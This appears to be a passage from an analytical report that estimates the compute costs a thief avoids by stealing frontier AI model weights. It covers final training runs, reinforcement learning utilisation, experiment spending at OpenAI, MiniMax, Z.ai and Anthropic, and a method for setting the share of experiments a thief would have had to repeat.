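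DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data." An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it contributes.

Much of the public took DeepSeek's figure for the final run as the cost of creating the model. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is defensible if "train" means only the final run, but readers could easily miss that condition. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argued that the numbers in circulation were not yet true, then added a note saying it mostly meant the general reaction, since DeepSeek had been open about the figure's limits. heise online also wrote that the sum was probably a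 small part of the total cost.

The misreading also reached research papers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) calls DeepSeek-V3 a direct competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4o and puts its cost at one fiftieth of that of comparable models. That implies about $280 million for the others, far more than estimates of their final runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP to train. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost $16 million to $80 million, or about three to fourteen times as much as DeepSeek's. Willison's own comparison was with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek was clearly efficient, but the ratio of fifty probably compares its final run with broader spending at another company.

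For a thief as capable as DeepSeek, about $5.6 million would be a fair entry for the final run of such a model.

Even so, the boundary of a final run is less clear than a single total suggests. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, gives a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour but objects to reporting a single dollar figure. During fine-tuning, its developers tried four learning rates (settings for how far each step changes the weights) side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. If a developer keeps the best of four such attempts, that one belongs to the final run and the other three are experiments. Here the whole comparison cost only about $74,000, so it hardly matters whether an estimator assigns it to the final run or to experiments, as long as it is counted exactly once. The choice could matter much more for models that rely heavily on post-training.

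### The trend since 2016 and the runs of 2026

Cottier and colleagues also measured how fast costs were growing. Their original summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covers 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The hardware and electricity cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). The revised paper uses 41 models and finds the same rate. Costs estimated from cloud prices grew by a factor of 2.6 a year in the first version and 2.5 in the second, so the growth rate depends much less on the choice of method than the cost of any single model does.

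Cottier and colleagues use this to forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They multiply GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 by 2.4 for every year, which gives about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Some people in the industry expected costs to rise faster. The researchers cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

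No published estimate shows a run that expensive in 2024 or 2025. Costs have nevertheless kept up with the forecast. Extending the trend from GPT-4 gives about $310 million for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, well below Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for that model. Epoch AI's later update of the trend still shows costs growing 2.4 times a year, and it puts the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

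The table below compares the estimates for these closed models with chip-hours for open ones, all priced at $2 an hour. The chips differ, so the dollar figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.4 million | $2.75 million | *Olmo 3* |
| gpt-oss 120B | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
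| Apertus-70B | about 6 million | $12 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | $62 million | Willison |
| GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million | $170–790 million | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million | Epoch AI |

No comparable figure exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. Their developers have not disclosed the compute or cost of a training run, and outsiders have only guessed. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known run, though larger ones have very probably taken place since.

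Company-wide spending figures don't establish the cost of a final training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for the year. These sums suggest that both companies could afford a billion-dollar run, but they don't show that either has done one.

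Estimating the cost of a 2026 run requires extrapolation, and the result depends heavily on the trend chosen. If costs grow 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a run in mid-2026 would cost about $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute of frontier language models is growing five times a year. A year of that growth takes 5e26 FLOP to 2.5e27, which would cost $4 billion on H100s at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, so the $4 billion figure is probably too high. Until a developer discloses more, $1 billion to $4 billion is a reasonable range for the largest run of 2026, and other leading models may have cost much less.

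## Accounting for post-training and reinforcement learning

The estimate of $0.8 billion for a run of 5e26 FLOP assumed that the chips reached 35% of their peak speed throughout. That is realistic for pre-training, but reinforcement learning (RL) uses chips much less efficiently, so the same number of FLOP takes more chip-hours. This hardly mattered while developers did little RL. For a recent model, an estimate based on pre-training alone can leave out a large part of what the thief would have paid for the run.

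### From a small addition to a main cost

Until around September 2024, most language model developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That changed with reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers found that more of this training kept improving the results.

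The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so post-training added about 5%. Of the $294,000, DeepSeek spent $202,000 on a separate model, R1-Zero; $10,000 on creating examples for fine-tuning; and $82,000 on training R1 itself. An estimator who excludes R1-Zero as an experiment is left with $92,000, less than 2% of the cost of the base model. Neither total includes DeepSeek's preparatory tests on a smaller model.

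When OpenAI (2025) released its reasoning model o3, it wrote that it had increased RL training compute by "an additional order of magnitude". It gave no absolute figure, so the amount could still have been small. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* interprets the tenfold increase as the step from o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, to o3. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year.

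xAI claimed to have reached that point by July 2025. The company's announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports the company's claim that Grok 4 took ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. xAI published no FLOP, chip-hours or dollars, and "scale" could refer to any of them. If RL matched pre-training in chip-hours, it accounted for about half the cost of the run. If it matched pre-training in FLOP, it probably accounted for well over half.

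In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported that it had applied 20 times more RL to the base model behind its earlier coding model, and that post-training had taken more compute than pre-training the base model (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). This is again a ratio of compute, and it would be easier to reach with a base model that took little compute to pre-train.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, both open-weight models, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The cost of pre-training has to be estimated. Pro uses 42 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 7.6e24 FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million. RL therefore added roughly a fifth to the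 cost of pre-training Pro, and the same calculation gives about 13% for Flash. The full cost of post-training is higher, because Xiaomi's figures leave out a short stage of fine-tuning before RL and a later stage in which the models learned from specialised teacher models.

Other open projects have used compute for post-training quite differently. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training used about 4,000 of roughly 250,000 chip-hours, or 1.6%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model built by continuing the pre-training of an existing one. Post-training took a third of the roughly 53,000 recorded chip-hours, but nearly all of that was fine-tuning on examples, and RL took only 763 hours. These records exclude discarded runs, tests and the original model's pre-training. Counting that pre-training would make post-training's share much smaller.

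An estimator therefore can't apply a standard percentage. RL could plausibly account for half the FLOP of a closed frontier model in 2026, but the evidence is mostly claims by two companies that were advertising how much RL they had done.

### Why a FLOP of RL costs more

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the model can predict every token in a passage in parallel. A chip therefore does a lot of arithmetic each time it loads a block of weights from memory, which keeps its arithmetic units busy.

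In RL, the model first generates the text it learns from. It writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to read the weights again but do only a little arithmetic with them, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory. Generating many attempts at once helps because the chips can use each block of weights for all of them. Xiaomi had the model attempt 1,568 tasks at a time, 16 times each, which produced about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.

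Some attempts take far longer than others, and chips that finish early can sit idle until the slowest attempts are done. Xiaomi reduced this waste by interrupting unfinished attempts and resuming them in the next round, though the chips then had to recompute the model's stored record of each interrupted attempt.

The model's attempts are then graded. A program may run the code that the model wrote, or another model may compare several attempts and judge which is best. Some of the work is wasted, because a task that the model solved every time, or never, doesn't show which attempts to prefer. Xiaomi filtered out such tasks before training on the rest. The chips adjust the weights only after these steps, and the chips that generate attempts need the new weights for later rounds.

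For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the RL cost, training on them for 43.5% and grading them for 12.7%. An estimate of RL cost therefore has to include generation and grading, because counting only the FLOP used to adjust the weights would leave out more than half of the total.

Good engineering can raise utilisation. xAI claims that new infrastructure and algorithms made its RL training six times as compute-efficient. A thief that had never run RL at this scale would probably have used compute less efficiently than the developer did.

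### Reworking the example

Suppose half of the 5e26 FLOP go to RL at 10% utilisation and half to pre-training at 35%, still at $2 per chip-hour.

- Pre-training: 2.5e26 FLOP take about 201 million chip-hours and cost $0.4 billion.
- RL: 2.5e26 FLOP take about 702 million chip-hours and cost $1.4 billion.

The run now costs $1.8 billion instead of $0.8 billion. RL accounts for half the FLOP but 78% of the cost. To adjust any estimate that assumed pre-training utilisation throughout, multiply it by:

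> 1 + RL share of FLOP × (pre-training utilisation ÷ RL utilisation − 1)

If half the FLOP go to RL, the factor is 1 + 0.5 × (35 ÷ 10 − 1), or 2.25. The next table shows the factor for the same run with other values in the formula.

| RL utilisation | 10% of FLOP in RL | 25% of FLOP in RL | 50% of FLOP in RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
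| 5% | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1% | $3.5 billion | $7.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed RL utilisation, and the most convenient source gives two different ranges for it. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% in their main text, but their appendix puts the 10th and 90th percentiles at 1% and 10%. If half the FLOP go to RL, the run costs $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion using the main text's range and $1.8 billion to $14.4 billion using the appendix's. The middle of the range also changes. Under the log-normal distribution that Denain and Wu use, the appendix implies a median utilisation of about 3.2%, which would put the run at $4.8 billion.

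Evidence from smaller runs supports the lower range. The EngGPT2 paper reports that utilisation in post-training stayed "well below 10%", and attributes this to token-by-token generation, frequent synchronisation, evaluation and small batches. Its totals for FLOP and chip-hours imply about 8% of the peak speed of its A100 chips. Xiaomi's figures suggest even lower utilisation. Its chart of the Pro run covers 30 training steps of 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens each. If those steps were the whole run, Pro trained on only about 0.1 trillion tokens in RL, and each token cost more than 60 times as much as one in pre-training. Assuming two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, utilisation would be roughly 1%. This estimate is crude because it ignores the graders' computation and the extra computation that long texts require, and because Xiaomi's chips and prices may differ from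 the ones assumed here.

Very low utilisation is hard to believe for the 5e26 example, however. At 1%, the RL half of the run would take about 7 billion chip-hours, or four years on a cluster of 200,000 H100s. At 10%, the same cluster would need about five months. A developer stuck at 1% would have done less RL, as Xiaomi did, or raised utilisation first. So 10% seems a sensible central value when RL makes up a large share of a frontier run, with a range of 5% to 20%. The appendix's range fits better for a small run by a less experienced developer.

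The adjustment applies only to costs calculated from FLOP. An estimate based on the number of chips and the length of the run already includes the hours chips spent waiting, so adjusting it would count the inefficiency twice. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 corresponds to 246 million chip-hours. If the run had used 5e26 FLOP, half of it for RL at 10% utilisation, it would have needed about 900 million chip-hours. xAI may have achieved much better utilisation or done less RL than its announcement suggests, or the FLOP estimate may be too high. If the 246 million chip-hours were split equally between pre-training at 35% utilisation and RL at 10%, they would yield only about 2e26 FLOP. None of these explanations would change the $490 million estimate, as long as the chip-hours are right.

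The running example, OpenAI in 2024, needs no adjustment either, because the estimate for GPT-4.5 was based on its training cluster. Post-training was also still small. If RL used 1% of the FLOP at 10% utilisation, the adjustment would add only 2.5%.

The lower utilisation of RL affects the estimate for 2026. The upper figure of $4 billion for the largest run assumed 35% utilisation throughout, but it would rise to $9 billion if half the FLOP were RL at 10% utilisation. Newer chips would reduce that by an unknown amount, so the upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower.

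### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. The comparison covers only the final training run.

Epoch AI argues that with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less because post-training started from such a low level. It estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold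 reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The dollar amounts are illustrative and aren't estimates for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI expects to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million.

That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or train the smaller model for longer. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. More RL would have required more experiments and more high-quality tasks, which take longer to prepare. A larger model also makes every attempt slower and more expensive. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been outperforming OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to serve. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one instead. Epoch AI's account is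 an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits what OpenAI had said about increasing RL for o3.

Extrapolating from earlier generations would have badly overestimated the cost of GPT-5's final run. Multiplying the $40 million cost of GPT-4's final run by a hundred gives $4 billion, before allowing for cheaper chips, but GPT-5's probably cost less than GPT-4.5's, which was roughly $400 million. Extrapolating from pre-training alone can instead underestimate the cost, because a developer that moves spending from pre-training to RL shrinks the pre-training run without necessarily reducing the total. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is probably smaller in dollars than in FLOP, because more of GPT-5's FLOP were RL. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though the final run was cheaper.

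The spread of reasoning techniques also lowered what a thief could save by stealing GPT-4.5. Before then, a follower that wanted a model as good at programming would have had to pay for a training run of similar size. Afterwards, it could have trained a smaller model for perhaps a tenth of the price.

Epoch AI expected the reduction to be temporary. Once post-training is a large part of the run, tripling it nearly triples the whole budget, so post-training compute can't keep growing tenfold every few months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without disclosing its training compute, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

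In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is more doubtful about further growth in RL. He finds that it typically takes 10,000 times more RL training to match the gain from 100 times more computation when a model is used. If he is right, developers will get more of their future gains by letting models reason for longer, and a thief has to pay for that computation too.

### Which version the thief took

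When post-training was 1% of the run, stealing the finished model rather than the base model made little difference to the cost. In the reworked example, the difference is $1.4 billion.

| Run | Final-run cost avoided with the base model | With the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $5.6 million | $5.9 million |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, RL only | about $12 million | about $15 million |
| 5e26 FLOP, half in RL | $0.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

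A thief who steals only the base model has to pay for RL or make do with a weaker model. During RL, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The score rose fairly steadily with spending, so a copy stolen halfway through RL would include part of the gain.

A company with the right staff can finish someone else's base model. Cursor did so legally with Composer 2. *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor built it from the open base model Kimi K2.5 through further pre-training and large-scale RL. This also shows why a stolen base model may save little. If an open one would serve the thief about as well, the cap in the formula brings the saving close to zero.

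The finished weights contain the results of RL but not the tasks, the graders or the software that ran them. The thief doesn't need these to use the model but would need them to continue the training, and the cost of buying them should be counted under data. Some of the post-training may be worth nothing to the thief. For example, OpenAI rebuilt its safety training data for o3 so that the model would refuse requests about biological threats and malware. A criminal group would never have paid for that, so its cost should be subtracted from the saving, although its share of the total is probably small.

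A thief who takes finished weights without the surrounding software still avoids the whole cost of the final training run, but has to pay to replace the software. Replacing it may cost more for recent models, because developers now use RL to teach them to work with particular tools. OpenAI trained o3 to search the web and run code, and Cursor trained Composer 2 to work in conditions close to those of its product. Without similar tools, a stolen copy of such a model can do less than the developer's version.

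Substitute harnesses (the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results) seem to work well, at least for programming. Xiaomi trained a model with four simple harnesses, then tested it with three unfamiliar ones. The average success rate with those three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between them and the familiar harnesses narrowed. One of the three was Codex, and OpenAI has published the code of its command-line version, so a thief could download it for free.

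## Adding experiments and failed runs

By the time a developer starts the run that produces a released model, it has usually spent several times the cost of that run on other computing, including experiments, unreleased models, and generating training data with existing models. This computing and the final runs together make up the developer's R&D compute, which excludes the computing that serves customers. In the formula, "experiments" means all R&D compute outside the final runs.

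### OpenAI's computing in 2024

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, training and research combined. It based this on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, which put the year's computing costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. The research figure covered only part of that year's research spending, because OpenAI spread such costs over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added training and research together because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

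The doubling is a guess. The total would be $6 billion with a three-year schedule, and $4 billion if OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right, because they fit what is known of OpenAI's revenue and losses that year.

A developer pays for a run some months before it releases the model. Epoch AI therefore compared 2024 spending with models that OpenAI released or announced about one quarter later, up to the end of March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive, at about $0.4 billion. For the others, Epoch AI set compute ranges, such as 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo, and assumed that reasoning models such as o1 took between 1% and 30% of the compute of their base models. The middles of all these ranges add up to about 4e25 FLOP, which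 would cost some $60 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's total for the final runs is roughly $0.5 billion, or 9.6% of R&D compute.

The share of R&D compute that went to final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI's low values for cluster size, run length and the price of a chip-hour were all correct, the share would be about 4%. Even if the high values were all correct, it would be only about 25%.

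### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu repeated the comparison for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their R&D compute in the listing documents. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate the cost of the final runs. The documents did not cover all of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months available and again moved the release window one quarter later.

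| Company | Spending period | Releases counted | R&D compute | Final-run share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Q2 2024 to Q1 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Q3 2024 to Q2 2025 | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai come from Denain and Wu's Monte Carlo simulation. In each draw, they picked one utilisation and one price per chip-hour and applied them to every model, reasoning that both depend mainly on the market and the period. If they had drawn separate values for each model, overestimates for some would have tended to offset underestimates for others, making the totals look more certain than they are.

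For models whose developers had disclosed too little, Denain and Wu also drew the compute from a range. Only one of these models, MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, matters much to the result. They put its cost at $5 million to $51 million (a 90% interval), with a median of $18 million, which they say is about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025. That median is over half of the $32 million in the table, perhaps because the medians of skewed distributions don't generally sum to the median of the total. They consider the estimate reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more, but that is a weak check on a range this wide.

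Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure probably understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the $141 million still includes research on Hailuo. If the other models stay at 12.2%, the company's share varies from about 16% to 48% across Hailuo 02's range.

Z.ai's share is, if anything, too high. The $216 million covers only the fees Z.ai paid to outside computing providers. Z.ai also used some of its own hardware, but Denain and Wu could not include that cost because the documents do not report it separately.

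All three figures are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug or prepare the next run. Final runs would therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars. Spending shares are the right ones here because we are estimating the saving in dollars.

### From shares to multipliers

Dividing 1 by the final-run share gives a multiplier that turns the cost of final runs into total R&D compute. It is roughly 10 for OpenAI, 4 for MiniMax and 8 for Z.ai. These multipliers include the final runs themselves, so an estimator who has already entered the final run in the formula has to subtract 1 before calculating the experiments:

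> Experiments = final runs × (1 ÷ final-run share − 1)

For OpenAI, this gives 9.4 times $480 million, or about $4.5 billion. The experiments cost about $109 million at MiniMax and $189 million at Z.ai.

An estimator who knows the total R&D compute should subtract the final runs from it to estimate the experiments, rather than use the multiplier. Suppose the estimate for GPT-4.5's final run is $100 million too high. With subtraction, the estimate for experiments is then $100 million too low, and the two errors cancel in the total. With a multiplier of 10, the same error adds $1 billion. The multiplier is also unreliable after an adjustment for reinforcement learning (RL), because low utilisation during RL makes the final run more expensive but may not raise the cost of experiments in the same proportion.

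Cottier and colleagues put the cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, including $40 million for the final run, which implies a much lower multiplier of about 2.3. Their multiplier is probably lower partly because it covers a single model, while the $5 billion for 2024 includes all of OpenAI's research that year.

### Company totals for 2025 and 2026

More recent accounts give much larger totals but are harder to use. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports R&D expenses of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, from leaked audited OpenAI accounts that he says the Financial Times verified. These figures include staff as well as computing, so they are ceilings for R&D compute.

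The 2024 figure of $7.81 billion fits Epoch AI's estimate, since $5 billion of computing would leave $2.8 billion for everything else. Even if all of it had been spent on computing, final runs would have been about 6% of the total, and the multiplier would have been 16.

For 2025, the accounts list $10.59 billion of R&D expenses paid to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was most likely the cost of training models. If he is right, OpenAI's R&D compute at least doubled in a year. At 9.6% of that spending, final runs would have cost about $1 billion. The final run for GPT-5, the company's main release that year, probably cost less than the $0.4 billion for GPT-4.5's. Other releases may have made up the difference. If they didn't, the final-run share fell and the multiplier for 2025 was above 10. That would fit Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 cost more to develop overall than GPT-4.5.

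Anthropic's accounts became public when it applied to list its shares by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the filing shows that compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. These figures include the cost of serving customers.

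Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) tried to separate the two. From the $8.95 billion, it subtracted the filing's $2.38 billion cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It then subtracted $640 million, its own upper estimate of the cost of serving free users. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of Claude, about five times as much as in the first half of 2025.

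The $5.93 billion is Tom's Hardware's estimate and does not appear in the filing. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Its internal use of Claude may also include work that has little to do with building models.

An amended filing of 2 November added the third quarter, in which Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is more than it spent in the whole first half. Some of the increase came from higher prices and some from serving customers, so the number of experiments may not have grown as much as spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came from short-term commitments,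 which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. The interim figures are also unaudited.

Compute and infrastructure made up $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The company spent $7.3 billion on computing in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

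| Company and period | Amount | What it covers | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | R&D compute | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $7.81 billion | All R&D expenses | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19.18 billion | All R&D expenses | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.59 billion | R&D expenses paid to Microsoft | Leaked audited accounts |
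| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | All compute and infrastructure | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | Training, research and internal use | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | All compute and infrastructure | Amended prospectus |

None of the figures reported from either company's accounts separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic was still revising its prospectus on 17 November, when it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so any new estimate should use the latest version filed with the regulator. But a better total for R&D compute would not be enough to calculate a multiplier. Denain and Wu could calculate one for MiniMax and Z.ai because those companies had published their models, but Anthropic keeps its models closed, so outsiders can't estimate its final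 runs with any confidence.

The totals still help check estimates for single runs. If final runs took the same share of Anthropic's $5.93 billion of R&D compute as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax, they would have cost $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in total. A $4 billion run, the top of the range suggested earlier for the largest run of 2026, would have taken two thirds of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in those six months. The lower end of that range looks more likely, at least for Anthropic.

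### Which experiments the thief avoids

One could argue that a thief avoids the cost of every experiment, because the weights reflect choices that the experiments settled. A developer can't tell in advance which of ten ideas will work, so the cost of finding the one that does includes the nine failures. Someone building an equally good model without knowing the results would probably fail about as often. For a thief who could learn nothing from anyone else, the full $4.5 billion of OpenAI's experiments might be a fair starting point.

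But a company's experiments serve several models. The $4.5 billion supported GPT-4o, Sora Turbo and the reasoning models as well as GPT-4.5, and some of it went into models that OpenAI released much later or not at all. Experiments that did not influence the stolen weights should not count towards the saving. For example, tests of video generation probably did little for a language model, and nothing OpenAI learned after GPT-4.5's training run ended could have affected its weights.

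An estimator should count the full cost of any experiment that helped produce the stolen model, even if other models used it too, and leave out experiments that served only other models. If a test of training data helped five models, a thief who wanted to build just one of them would still have needed the whole test. Dividing its cost among the five, as an accountant would, therefore understates what the thief saves.

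The estimator also should not assign experiments to models in proportion to the cost of their final runs, because this would put more than 80% of OpenAI's experiments under GPT-4.5 and very little under the reasoning models. The reasoning models' final runs were cheap, but their methods were new and probably took a lot of research. Without the developer's internal records, a wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a precise formula.

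Knowledge spreads, which is another reason to count less than the full cost. Denain and Wu note that competitors learn from publications and rumours, train on text from leading models, and study how those models behave to work out how developers built them. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Employees who change jobs also take know-how with them. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, for instance, a follower would have had to work out for itself how to train one. After DeepSeek published its method for R1 in 2025, the follower could skip much of that work, so the repeat share for the same experiments fell within months.

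A follower can also skip most dead ends without hearing about them. If a paper describes a design that works, its readers don't need to test the designs its developer rejected. They still need to run some experiments, because settings that worked for one developer may not suit another's chips or data, and a large run is too expensive to start without smaller test runs. The repeat share for a follower is therefore well below one but above zero.

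### What followers spend on experiments

If followers can skip experiments that the leaders had to do, they should be able to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. Denain and Wu tested this with their three companies. MiniMax used 22.6% of its R&D compute for final runs, more than twice OpenAI's share, as the argument predicts. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of drawing over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, which would be one way to learn from a leader. But Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. There is weak evidence that Z.ai learned from Claude too, since its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this because the model could have picked it up from AI-generated text on the web.

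Three companies are too few to settle the question. The error ranges are wide, and MiniMax's apparent difference from the others depends on Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share is about the same as Z.ai's. The companies also sell different products, which may affect how much they experiment.

Even with data from many more companies, the final-run share would be an imperfect measure of how much work followers skip. A follower that saves money on old questions may spend it on new ones to try to overtake the leader. Its final-run share would then look like the leader's, even though it had repeated very little of the leader's work. MiniMax and Z.ai spent only 2% and 4% as much on experiments as OpenAI did. But they also trained much cheaper models, so these figures don't show how much of OpenAI's work a follower could have skipped.

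The ratios give a rough estimate of the repeat share. For every dollar of final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on experiments, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. If a follower building a frontier model needed experiments in the same proportion as Z.ai or MiniMax, it would spend 76% or 36% as much on them as OpenAI did, respectively. Leaving out the Hailuo models would raise MiniMax's figure to 76% too. This evidence is thin, but nothing better is available.

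### Setting the repeat share

An estimator can work out the experiments term in four steps:

1. Take the developer's R&D compute for the year that ended about one quarter before the stolen model's release, and subtract the final runs.
2. Remove experiments that served only other models.
3. Judge how much this thief would have had to spend on the rest, as a fraction of what the developer spent, if it had started without any results of its own. This fraction depends on what was public at the date of the theft and on how efficiently the thief works.
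4. Judge how much of that work the thief had already done before the theft, and remove it.

The repeat share is the fraction from step 3 multiplied by the part that remains after step 4. Step 2 must stay separate from it, because lowering the repeat share for a company's video research after already removing the video experiments would make the same deduction twice.

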